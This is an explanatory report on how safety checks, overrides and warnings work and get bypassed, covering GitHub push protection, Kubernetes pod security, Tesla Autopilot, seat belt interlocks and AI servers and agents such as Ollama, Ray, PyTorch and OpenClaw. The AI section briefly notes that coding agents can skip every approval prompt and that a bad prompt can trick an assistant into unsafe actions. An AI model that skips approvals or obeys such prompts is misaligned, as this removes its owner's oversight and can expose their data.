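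Forgetting matters less when a failure is obvious. If a web application's database refuses to start, the site goes down and someone complains within minutes. In the hospital, a missing dose of warfarin went unnoticed for up to three days. A computer failure can also go unnoticed for months if, for example, a backup program refuses to run because of an unsafe setting and its owner finds out only when he needs a backup.

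The most important difference is that an operator who sets a password still has a working database, whereas a doctor who obeys the alert has to give up a drug that the patient may need. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 of its patients a year receive both warfarin and the antibiotic, sometimes with good reason. The software could not identify the justified combinations from the prescriptions alone.

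Strom thought hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, and gave the example of a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. A customer database open to the internet without a password is similar, since hardly anyone legitimately needs one. The home internet customer who used an open connection to watch his security camera is more like the patient who needs both drugs.

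## Overrides, exceptions and gradual enforcement

A check that blocks risky configurations needs an override for cases where the operator is right to continue. Its designers have to decide who can use the override, what that person must do first and how long the permission lasts. If many existing systems would fail the check, the designers may also have it only warn for a while before it starts to block.

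Checks for leaked keys show most of these choices. A key, or secret, is a string of characters that a program uses to log in to a service, such as a cloud account or a payment company. Developers should store keys separately from their code, but many paste them in for convenience. Once they upload the code to a shared repository, anyone who can read the code can use the key. In a survey for *Pushed by Accident* (2022), 30.3% of participants reported first-hand experience of such a leak.

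### GitHub's move from alerts to blocks

GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, at first searched for keys only in code that developers had already uploaded. When it found one, it only sent a warning.

In April 2022 GitHub added push protection for customers of its paid security service. When a developer pushes, or uploads, changes to a repository, GitHub scans them before accepting them and blocks the upload if it finds a key. The developer sees what kind of key it is, where it is and how to remove it, and can either remove it and push again or override the block by choosing a reason. GitHub records a closed alert if the developer classes the key as a false alarm or test data, and an open one if the developer promises to fix it later. Administrators get an email about every override, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public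 repositories*.

The required reason makes this a gate, but a weak one, because nobody checks the reason before the code goes through. Giving a reason takes hardly more effort than confirming. The email may still discourage careless overrides, since a colleague could ask about them afterwards.

GitHub extended the block to everyone else in stages. In August 2023 it let all users turn push protection on, and announced in *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* that the protection would soon be on by default. GitHub made it the default for public repositories in February 2024. Users can still switch it off, but in *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) GitHub recommends leaving it on and overriding single blocks when necessary.

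GitHub reported in 2025 that the new default had blocked millions of secrets. It also reported that more than 39 million secrets had leaked across the site in 2024. It had earlier counted over a million leaks on public repositories in the first eight weeks of 2024. The two leak counts cover different parts of the site, so they can't show whether leaks became rarer after the change. A count of blocks also includes harmless strings that look like keys.

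### How often developers override a block

GitHub (2023) shows each organisation its own blocks and overrides, and the reasons developers gave for overriding, but GitHub's announcements include no override rate for the whole site. The best figures come from *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022), a study of a similar check at XTech, the paper's name for a large American software company.

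XTech's check also blocked uploads. A developer could override it once by adding a special phrase to the description of the change, or silence it permanently for a particular string. From June 2019 to May 2020, developers overrode slightly more than half of the warnings, using the one-time override for 44.2% and the permanent one for 7.2%. They removed the suspected key after 26.2% of warnings and abandoned the upload after 22.4%.

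Rahman and colleagues then asked 451 developers who had overridden a block in the past week whether the check had been right, and 113 answered.

| Answer | Developers |
|---|---|
| It was not a real key | 50 (44%) |
| It was real and will stay in the code | 16 (14%) |
| It was real and is already gone | 16 (14%) |
| It was real and will be removed | 9 (8%) |
| It was in the code before | 7 (6%) |
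| Other | 15 (13%) |

Rahman and colleagues count the first and fifth answers together as false alarms, which gives 50%. But a key that was already in the code can still be real, so 44% is a better estimate of how often developers thought the check was wrong. If the answers were representative of all overrides, 100 blocks would lead to about 51 overrides, including 23 false alarms and at least 19 real keys, seven of which developers would leave in place.

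These numbers are rough. Nobody verified the survey answers, and a developer who has just let a real key through has some reason to call the warning a false alarm. The survey also counted each person once, although a fifth of the developers who were blocked accounted for 85% of the overridden warnings. The number of real keys the check kept out is also unknown, because some of the 49 blocks without an override were probably false alarms too.

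The developers who planned to leave a real key in place mostly thought it didn't matter. Eight of the reasons they ticked were that the key was not for a live product, and six were that it protected nothing of value. They may have been right, since the check doesn't identify what a key gives access to. But Rahman and colleagues argue that attackers can use an unimportant key to reach more valuable systems.

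Of the nine who planned to remove the key later, four were unsure how to store it properly, three had a deadline, and three had tried to remove it but ran out of time. On average, developers pushed 6.6 times before the check no longer detected a key, compared with 2.6 times before a one-time override. A few extreme cases inflate the first figure, but the override was clearly easier. One developer used it by mistake. He had undone the wrong change, so the key was still there, and he assumed that the check had not detected his correction.

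### Keys that stay valid after an alert

Overrides would matter less if owners quickly cancelled leaked keys after an alert. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) looked for keys in the code of about 10 million live websites rather than on GitHub. They found 1,748 that worked, including one belonging to a major international bank. They emailed the owners, sent a reminder after a week and tested the keys daily for two weeks, then once more after nearly six months. Most of the 9,746 emails bounced, but 71% of the sites received at least one, and the results cover those sites.

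| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Half of the exposures were gone within two weeks, but only 26% of the keys had stopped working. Removing a key from a website is not enough, because anyone who copied it can still use it, and old copies of the page may remain online. After 172 days, 56% of the keys still worked. The number of exposures had risen again, which Demir and colleagues attribute to owners accidentally republishing the same keys.

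The study had no control group, so it can't show how many owners would have acted without an email. Past records suggest that few would have, since only about 10% of keys disappeared in the first month after exposure. The study also undercounted working keys because a few services blocked the researchers' tests.

Owners may have thought removal was enough, or feared breaking other programs that used the same key. The results differed by service, with owners cancelling 55% of the keys for Amazon's cloud service but only one for the messaging service Telegram.

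This is a good argument for catching keys before publication, when a developer only has to delete a line, rather than afterwards, when he has to cancel the key and replace it everywhere. But it does not show that a block works better than a prominent warning at the same moment, because a block before the upload differs from an email afterwards in both timing and force. For public code, a warning that lets the upload continue would often come too late, since attackers typically exploit exposed secrets within seconds, according to GitHub. An operator who reads a startup warning about a missing password, though, may still have time to set one.

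### Asking a second person

An organisation can also take the override away from the developer. In GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*, the organisation chooses people or teams who may override a block, and everyone else has to send them a request. The reviewers get an email with a link, look at the details and approve or deny the request. According to GitHub's instructions for reviewers, the request expires if they do neither within seven days.

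*Secret scanning's delegated bypass controls for push protection (public beta)* (GitHub, 2024) describes controls meant to lower override rates in organisations where many working keys get through. GitHub lets these organisations see how many bypass requests they receive and how long reviews take, but the announcement includes no results, so it is unclear whether reviewers refuse many requests or approve nearly all of them.

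Reviewing overrides takes a lot of time if the check is often wrong. XTech's developers overrode about 73,000 warnings in a year. If each review had taken five minutes, the total would have been about 6,000 hours, a year's work for three full-time employees. Reviewers with that workload would probably soon start approving requests without reading them.

Waiting for a reviewer can also delay urgent repairs. GitHub's example of a good reason for an override is a developer who has to fix an outage at once and deal with the key afterwards. If the only reviewer is asleep, the outage continues. But the request reaches the reviewer automatically, whereas doctors in the warfarin trial had to remember to make a phone call. The people on the list, whom the organisation trusts most, can always override blocks themselves, so the check is weakest for them.

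XTech makes the second check after letting the overridden code through, and other scans keep tracking the suspected key. If the key is real, the team must cancel and replace it within a period set by the project's security experts. This keeps work moving, and Rahman and colleagues recommend it. The approach suits private code, which only colleagues can read in the meantime, but on a public repository a stranger could use the key before the second check found it.

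### Exceptions with an end date

An override can apply to one action or to all future ones. XTech's one-time override covers a single upload, while its permanent override leaves a note in the code and turns off the check for that string. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a review of research on tools that search code for security flaws, describes a similar ignore list for findings that turn out to be false.

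Permanent exceptions spare people repeated false alarms, but they can outlast the reason for them. A developer might exempt a test database's password from a check while the database holds only invented data. If the database held real customer records two years later, the check would still not flag the password.

An exception that expires is a compromise. Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for enforcing rules on cloud systems, lets an administrator give an exemption an end date. After that date the rule applies again, although the record of the exemption remains. Someone then has to fix the problem or justify another exemption. If everyone has forgotten the end date, the rule may suddenly block an urgent change, so the owner needs advance notice.

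GitHub's seven-day limit applies to requests that nobody has answered. Its purpose is to clear the queue, not to make exceptions expire.

### Why people switch a check off

Overrides weaken a check, but they also give people an alternative to disabling it. If people can get past a false alarm only by turning the check off, it will also miss every later danger. Some sellers of ready-made machine images removed Redis's protected mode for all their customers, and some coding agents have a mode that skips every approval prompt.

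False alarms are the most common complaint in the research. Over two-thirds of the papers covered in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* mention them, nearly twice as many as mention the next most common problem, unclear output. Developers can spend hours on a finding before they discover that nothing is wrong, and they then trust the tool less. The count of papers measures how widespread the complaint is, but not how often it leads anyone to switch a check off. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak and colleagues, 2023) cites an older argument that a tool with many false alarms may end up catching nothing, because people stop using it.

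Basak and colleagues compared the accuracy of such tools. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, so one in four of its findings was a false alarm. The next best tool reached 46%, so more than half of its findings were false alarms.

The share of suspected keys that work depends largely on what the keys look like. Telegram's keys have a distinctive form, and 85% of the strings that Demir and colleagues' software identified as Telegram keys worked. For GitHub keys, the software searched for any run of 40 characters of a certain type, which also matches many harmless identifiers. It found 1.9 million candidates, of which 119 worked.

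In 2021, GitHub changed the format of its own keys and started working with other companies to make keys easier to recognise. When push protection began the next year, it covered only 69 types of key that GitHub could detect reliably. GitHub's scanner looked for more than 100 types, and the others still led to an alert after the upload. GitHub thus blocked uploads only where it was rarely wrong and warned people elsewhere. The drawback is that an ordinary password with no recognisable format can get past the block.

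Better accuracy would not remove every reason for bypassing a check. More than a third of the developers in XTech's survey said they had overridden a warning about a real key. In certain companies, a key that GitHub blocked in the company's repository could also get through, without an override, in a developer's personal copy of it. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) addresses this gap.

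### One rule in three modes

An administrator can first run a rule as a warning to find out how many false alarms it would cause as a block. Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many machines in units called pods, has this option built in. A pod can request powers that it rarely needs, such as access to all files on the machine, and an intruder who breaks into a pod with such powers may be able to take over the machine.

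Kubernetes compares each pod with one of three security levels. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" forbids the best-known dangerous powers, and "restricted" is stricter than baseline. The administrator chooses a level and one or more modes for each namespace, which is a named section of the system. In warn mode, Kubernetes accepts a pod that breaks the rule but returns a message to whoever submitted it. In audit mode, it accepts the pod and adds a note to a central log. In enforce mode, it rejects the pod. The default level is "privileged", so every pod passes unless someone changes the settings.

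If an administrator sets "baseline" to warn and audit for a month, the log will list the programs that enforcement would have stopped and the requirement each one failed. Some need only a one-line change. Others legitimately need something that baseline forbids, such as a program that collects log files from every machine, and the administrator can move these to a namespace with a looser level. The administrator can also measure the false-alarm rate before enforcement stops any program.

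The administrator needs the audit log because a warning that Kubernetes returns to an automated script may go unread. The trial month misses programs that start only once a quarter. He can also do a dry run, in which Kubernetes lists the running pods that would break the new rule but does not apply it.

Warnings are still useful after enforcement begins. Developers usually submit a description called a Deployment, and Kubernetes creates the pods from it. Warn and audit modes check this description, but enforce mode checks only the pods. With enforcement alone, a developer can see that the Deployment was accepted and not realise that none of its pods has started. Kubernetes also leaves existing pods running when the rule takes effect and rejects only their replacements. A program that breaks the rule may therefore run for months and then fail to come back after a crash.

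### Do people use the time to prepare?

A warning period helps the administrator plan, but it prepares everyone else only if they fix their systems before it ends. A good test would randomly assign teams to immediate enforcement, warnings with a fixed end date, or warnings without one, and compare the fixes and disruption in each group. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence is indirect.

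People who respond to a warning seem to do so mostly early. In the website study, owners cancelled 310 keys in the first 14 days, or about 22 a day, and another 205 over the next 158 days, or about 1.3 a day. The easiest cases probably came first. The owners also had no deadline, and setting one might have brought a second wave of cancellations. Elastic had likewise found that people postponed fixes and then forgot them.

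The XTech survey is slightly more encouraging. Of the 25 developers who overrode the block for a real key and said they had since removed it or still intended to, 16 had already removed it, within about a week. But more time would not have helped those who didn't know how to store a key safely, because they needed instructions.

Users had about six months to turn on GitHub's protection themselves before GitHub began blocking by default. GitHub still found more than a million leaks on public repositories in roughly the last eight weeks before the change. Many users had evidently not prepared, but without a count from before the announcement, we can't tell whether some had.

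The clearest success is GitHub's clean-up of its own code, where a scan had found more than 20,000 suspected keys. GitHub first turned on push protection everywhere, without letting teams opt out, so that the number could not grow. It then closed about 18,000 alerts from five repositories, all for test data or keys that no longer worked. For the remaining 2,000 or so, it had to find out which keys were live and who could replace them, and many repositories had no clear owner. It assigned the alerts to teams and made the results part of how it measured their work. After nine months no alerts were open, although GitHub had dismissed some of them with a recorded reason instead of fixing them. GitHub sells the tools it used, and it had no comparison group. Its account differs from the others in that each team was assigned specific alerts and managers checked whether it had dealt with them.

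## Driver assistance on roads it was not designed for

Like GitHub, car makers have to choose between blocking a risky action and only warning about it. Many new cars can stay in their lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. The driver is the operator here, and can make the system unsafe within seconds by turning it on where the maker advises against it or by not paying attention.

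### A manual or a map

Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's manual describes Autosteer as a feature for attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of crossings. But drivers can turn it on elsewhere, so the limit on where to use it is only a warning, and many drivers may never open the manual.

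General Motors designed its Super Cruise system, introduced in 2017, to refuse to work on roads that the company has not mapped in advance, so drivers have to steer for themselves there. The car also has a camera that monitors where the driver is looking, because the map restriction can't ensure that the driver is awake.

The argument over limiting where drivers can use these systems goes back to May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict their systems to the conditions they were built for. After a similar crash in 2019, the NTSB reported Tesla's position that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable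 to use them.

This argument has some merit, since a driver can see fog or roadworks that are not on any map, and some unmapped roads are probably as easy for the system as a highway. But the argument assumes that the driver knows the system's limits and is watching the road. It also leaves out other road users, who have no say in the decision.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its own inquiry into the 2016 crash without identifying a defect trend. NHTSA noted that Tesla had by then added a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored the car's alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

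### What NHTSA found in the crashes

NHTSA opened a larger investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, Autopilot was not fully on, or Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash.

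In 211 of the remaining crashes, 13 of them fatal, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of the 211, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of those, the estimate was at least five seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 500 feet. In 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA had data on drivers' reactions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

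These drivers had passed Tesla's attention check. It mainly detected hands on the wheel, so a driver could pass while looking at a phone.

Some of the crashes happened on roads that Autopilot was not meant for. In March 2023 a Tesla in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. In July 2023 a Tesla on a rural highway in Virginia hit a truck turning across its path, in a crash much like the one in 2016. If Autopilot had been restricted to controlled-access highways, neither driver could have used it on those roads, although they might have been inattentive without it. That limit would not prevent a crash into a fire engine parked on a highway where Autopilot is allowed. NHTSA's tables sort the crashes by what happened rather than by type of road, so they don't show how many the limit could have affected.

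The crash data don't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more likely. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment, and only 18% of crashes reported to police involve airbags. The data also leave out drivers who saw a hazard and avoided a crash by braking. NHTSA therefore relied partly on how avoidable the crashes looked and how other makers had designed their systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers with a system they could use so freely. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and then switched Autosteer off. Other systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed assisting them, which gave drivers more reason to stay involved.

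### What drivers learn from reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (*Finding windows of opportunity*, 2024) studied how people respond to Autopilot's reminders over time. The researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurers fund. They lent 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and filmed them.

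The car detected the drivers' hands only through the slight turning force they applied to the wheel. When it detected no force, it displayed a silent message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it sounded a tone after up to about 15 seconds, and then more tones. These warnings left Autopilot available, but at the final stage the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

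| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and last weeks, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before responding. This differs from habituation because they still noticed the alerts.

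The video supports this interpretation. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. They also spent more time looking away from the road and more time on other activities, such as using a phone. They still took a little under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but those who let go again after the alert did so about a second sooner.

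Drivers could also stop an alert without paying attention to the road. In 126 cases they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The alert also drew their eyes away from the road, because its message was on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, but 56% of the time during it.

Many of the reminders must have seemed wrong to the drivers. In about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts in which the driver's hands were visible.

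Mueller and colleagues consider the lockout an effective deterrent because 13 of the 16 lockouts happened in the first two weeks. But one driver accounted for 12 of them, and the study had no group without lockouts. That driver might have adapted to the alerts even without the lockouts. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on, so they may not have understood the message that it was unavailable.

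The drivers mostly learned to satisfy the sensor, but this may still have helped, because their long lapses became rarer and looking away for a long time is more dangerous than a brief glance. The study can't show whether this benefit outweighed the harm from the increase in short lapses, because it examined behaviour only around the alerts and did not measure crashes.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. In a similar IIHS study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, the 29 participants (Malay Mail, 2024) were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system (CleanTechnica, *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology*, 2024). They were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when they drove without it (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*). An earlier study of Volvo drivers found that their likelihood of appearing disengaged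 more than doubled over a month of using the system (IIHS, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*). These findings also concern behaviour and do not include crash rates.

### The recall and its aftermath

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The remedy was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

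- a larger reminder, placed higher on the screen in two models
- closer monitoring just after a driver turns Autopilot on
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly force Autopilot to disengage
- an option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the lever instead of two.

The last change addressed drivers accidentally switching off Autosteer by turning the wheel while cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA had found 111 crashes in which this happened. With the new option, both functions switch off together, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

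None of the five changes stops a driver from using Autopilot on an unsuitable road. Tesla's remedy for use off the highway was to demand more attention from drivers there.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure does not measure whether drivers behaved differently. Drivers had to find the single-pull option in a menu and turn it on themselves. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that NHTSA was in effect asking Tesla how it could have a remedy that "doesn't actually get turned on".

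NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 to find out whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, nine of them frontal collisions like those in the earlier investigation. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. They could also change the single-pull setting while driving.

Twenty crashes happened despite the update, but it may have prevented others. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how far people had driven with and without the update. It asked Tesla for those distances by week, the number of reminders, and the number of cars with the single-pull option turned on. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists the start of this inquiry but no result. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it could make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, according to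 Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

Tesla now relies mainly on the cabin camera to check that drivers are paying attention. The camera can follow a driver's eyes, so it comes closer to measuring attention than a steering wheel sensor does. But Tesla's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, says the monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a police car on a closed section of a California highway, and its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

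Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a separate Tesla product with more abilities than Autopilot, but the driver still has to supervise it. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects glare, fog and other causes of poor visibility, and upgraded the inquiry after nine crashes, one of them fatal. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla about FSD's potential failure to alert drivers early enough to respond. Even an attentive driver may get no useful warning if FSD does not detect that its visibility has deteriorated.

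Recent crash counts are hard to interpret. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths in November. These counts aren't adjusted for use, so they could rise simply because people use the systems more. In its reports on three fatal crashes between October 2025 and May 2026, Tesla concealed whether the car was on a road within the system's approved operating area, according to *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (OhMyGeek!, 2026). Without this information, outsiders can't count the crashes on roads where the system should have been off.

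### Seat belts and the 1974 interlock

Car makers that consider having driver assistance refuse to turn on have reason to worry about angry customers. In the early 1970s, new American cars had a buzzer and a light to remind people to fasten their seat belts, and many people ignored them. NHTSA then required most 1974 models to have an interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Roadside observers found about twice as much belt use in these cars as in 1973 models, which had only the reminder.

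Many drivers hated the seat belt interlock. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Some people disconnected the interlock, while others kept the belt buckled and sat on it. In October 1974, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks. It also barred the agency from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, so anger at the interlock led to a weaker warning as well.

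Car makers later added longer reminders voluntarily. In a small field experiment published in 2019, IIHS researchers lent cars to people who did not always wear a seat belt. Persistent chimes and an interlock that limited the car's speed each raised belt use by about a third compared with an intermittent reminder. A persistent chime leaves the car fully usable, but its unpleasant noise gives the driver a reason to buckle up.

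This result may not carry over to attention reminders. A seat belt protects people just as well if they buckled up only to stop a noise, and it stays fastened for the whole trip, so more belt use is good evidence of fewer deaths. But a quick response to an attention reminder is poor evidence of fewer crashes, because a driver may nudge the wheel to stop the alert and look away again a second later.

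The 1974 interlock also restricted drivers much more than a limit on Autopilot would. It could leave people stranded, whereas a driver who can't turn on lane-keeping can still drive home. General Motors has sold Super Cruise with road limits for years, but its customers knew about them when they bought the car. Tesla would have to restrict a feature that about two million owners are used to using on any road, and they might react more like the drivers of 1974.

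## AI servers and agents run in unsafe configurations

Like database operators ten years earlier, people who run AI software on their own machines have to decide whether to let other machines connect and whether to require a password. Many have never run a server before. An unsafe configuration can also do more harm than it would with a database, because an AI agent may be able to read its owner's email, send messages and run commands.

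### Model servers without a password

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, listens only on the loopback address by default. An operator can open it to the network by changing one setting. The official container image ships with that setting already changed because connections from outside the container would otherwise fail, as they would with Redis. The loopback default is secure, but Ollama has no password of its own, so once the address is changed, anyone who can reach the server can use the model.

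Ray, a system that spreads computing work over many machines, runs whatever code its users submit, so a stranger who can reach it may be able to run code too. For years its makers advised operators to keep it on a trusted network but did not require a password. Security researchers reported this as a flaw in 2023, but Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disagreed. After reports of attacks in 2024, Anyscale released a tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a Ray system. Ray later added authentication with a token, a long string that works like a password. Operators had to run the tool and turn on authentication themselves, so both measures helped only those who already suspected a problem.

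vLLM, which serves models to many users at once, also accepts requests without a password unless the operator sets one. It has some extra functions for developers, which are off by default. If someone turns them on, vLLM logs a security warning against using them in production and then starts normally. The person who turned them on presumably knew what they were for. A colleague who takes over the server a year later would benefit more from the warning, but it appears among the many routine lines that vLLM logs while it loads a model.

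### PyTorch's change of default

PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, long loaded model files unsafely by default. Its usual file format can hold instructions as well as numbers, so opening a stranger's model can run the stranger's code. In 2022 PyTorch added a restricted loading mode that accepts only numbers and a short list of harmless types, but programmers had to turn it on.

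In July 2024, version 2.4 began printing a warning whenever a program loaded a file without choosing between the two methods. The warning explained the danger and announced that a future release would make restricted loading the default. Version 2.6 made that change in January 2025, and files containing anything outside the permitted list then caused an error. Enforcement was gradual, but programmers had no deadline because the warning gave no date or version number for the change.

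PyTorch's warning often reached people who had not written the line that loads the file, such as someone running another person's image generator. They could ignore it because the program still worked. After the change, the program may stop, and its author is much more likely to hear about the problem.

The error message has the same weakness as the one in Redis. It first suggests returning to the unrestricted method, with a caution to do this only for files from a trusted source, and then explains how to add the missing types to the permitted list. The first remedy is quicker and works for almost any file.

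Programmers who heeded the warning early were also less safe than they thought. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even under restricted loading in versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw. Much of the code that uses PyTorch is public, so researchers could count how many projects changed the relevant line during the six months of warnings and how many did so only after their programs broke.

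### Databases behind apps that AI tools build

AI coding tools let people create a web app by describing what they want. Many of these apps, including ones made with Lovable, keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. A visitor's browser can query the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the app. This is safe only if the database has access rules, such as a rule that customers may read only their own orders. Without rules, a visitor could read every customer's orders.

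Supabase has turned on this protection for tables that people create by hand in its dashboard, but not for tables created with database commands, which AI tools typically use. The dashboard shows a warning about unprotected tables, but the app's owner may have no reason to open the dashboard, because the AI tool did the setup and the app appears to work.

In 2025 Lovable added a security scan to its own tool, where owners were more likely to see the result. The first version checked whether a table had access rules but not whether they were correct, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed.

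### OpenClaw's default and its gate

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine and can act through email, calendars and other services. Its developer first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of copies visible on the internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week.

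Its central program, the gateway, connects the assistant to its owner's devices and chat apps and provides a web page for controlling it. Anyone with the gateway's token has nearly complete control of the assistant, so the gateway's network address and token matter more than most other settings.

Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw accepts connections from other machines by default. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found that it listens on all networks by default, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Censys reported that it listens only locally. The project's records support Censys for ordinary installations. Clawdbot's *fix*, a code change from late January, includes a passage of the manual that already listed loopback, which accepts only local connections, as the default. The quick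 setup also selected loopback.

Containers are an exception, at least now. According to the October 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway in a container listens on every address unless the operator chooses otherwise. Whether outsiders can reach it depends on how the operator connects the container to the network. SecurityScorecard's description would fit these installations, but the exception may be newer than its scan. OpenClaw's *Changelog* describes the automatic address setting as "loopback-first" in version 2026.1.21, released shortly before the surge.

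The gateway had protection beyond its address. Even before the late January change, it refused to start if an operator opened it to other machines with authentication off. This refusal is a gate, like CouchDB's requirement for an administrator account, because setting a token or password lifts it. The error message includes instructions for setting one and offers no way to continue without it. It also describes a common mistake, putting the token under the wrong name in the configuration file. The quickest way past this error therefore protects the gateway, unlike the quickest way past the Redis error, which leaves the database open.

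The gate did not apply to a gateway that listened only on loopback. Such a gateway accepted connections from local programs without a token unless the operator had set one. But strangers can still reach it if the operator runs a reverse proxy on the same machine, because the proxy forwards requests from outside. Version 2026.1.24-3 tightened the handling of these connections, and after Clawdbot's *fix* to the project's security audit, the audit began rating a local gateway without authentication as a critical problem.

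Version 2026.1.29 also required authentication for local connections, except for users identified by Tailscale, a private networking service. It removed the mode without authentication, and the setup program stopped offering to turn authentication off. The October manual mentions that mode again, so some form of it has evidently returned. The gate still applies to gateways that listen beyond loopback.

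A gate that requires a token can still accept one that protects nothing. In January, a bug could turn a missing token into the literal word "undefined". The developers fixed it in version 2026.1.30, and the gateway now rejects blank tokens, the words "undefined" and "null", and the example tokens printed in the manual. The audit only warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. This division is sensible because a short token may be adequate on a private network, while a published one is useless.

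By default, the gateway also refuses to start until its configuration file sets it to run in local mode, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI*, though an option overrides this for tests. Some operators have trouble with this refusal, and in version 2026.1.21 the project added an entry about it to its troubleshooting guide. These operators probably mistook the deliberate stop for a fault, as two participants did in the phishing experiment by Egelman and colleagues.

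### What operators saw during setup

Accounts also conflict on whether OpenClaw warned people during setup, which depended on when and how they installed it. Version 2026.1.14-1, released about two weeks before the surge, added a security prompt to the setup program, and version 2026.1.29 strengthened the prompt's wording.

The full warning appears in a version of OpenClaw's setup code from after the project was last renamed. It describes the assistant as a hobby project in beta that can read files and run actions, and that a bad prompt can trick into unsafe behaviour. It advises people who aren't comfortable with basic security not to run the assistant, and to ask someone experienced for help before exposing it to the internet. The program then asks, "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?" The default answer is no, so pressing Enter without reading ends the setup.

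This is a confirmation, and a fairly strict one, but a script can skip it with an option called "accept-risk". An operator who starts a ready-made image may be relying on someone else's script. Anyone who installed the program before mid-January would not have seen the prompt at the time.

The prompt also appears before the operator has chosen any settings, so it can't identify an unsafe one. Someone might agree that the assistant is risky in general, then open it to the internet days later. If a token were in place, the gateway would start without another prompt. In another version, OpenClaw's setup code prompts the operator more specifically to confirm they understand that the assistant is meant for one person and that sharing it requires tighter security. This at least describes a situation the operator can recognise later.

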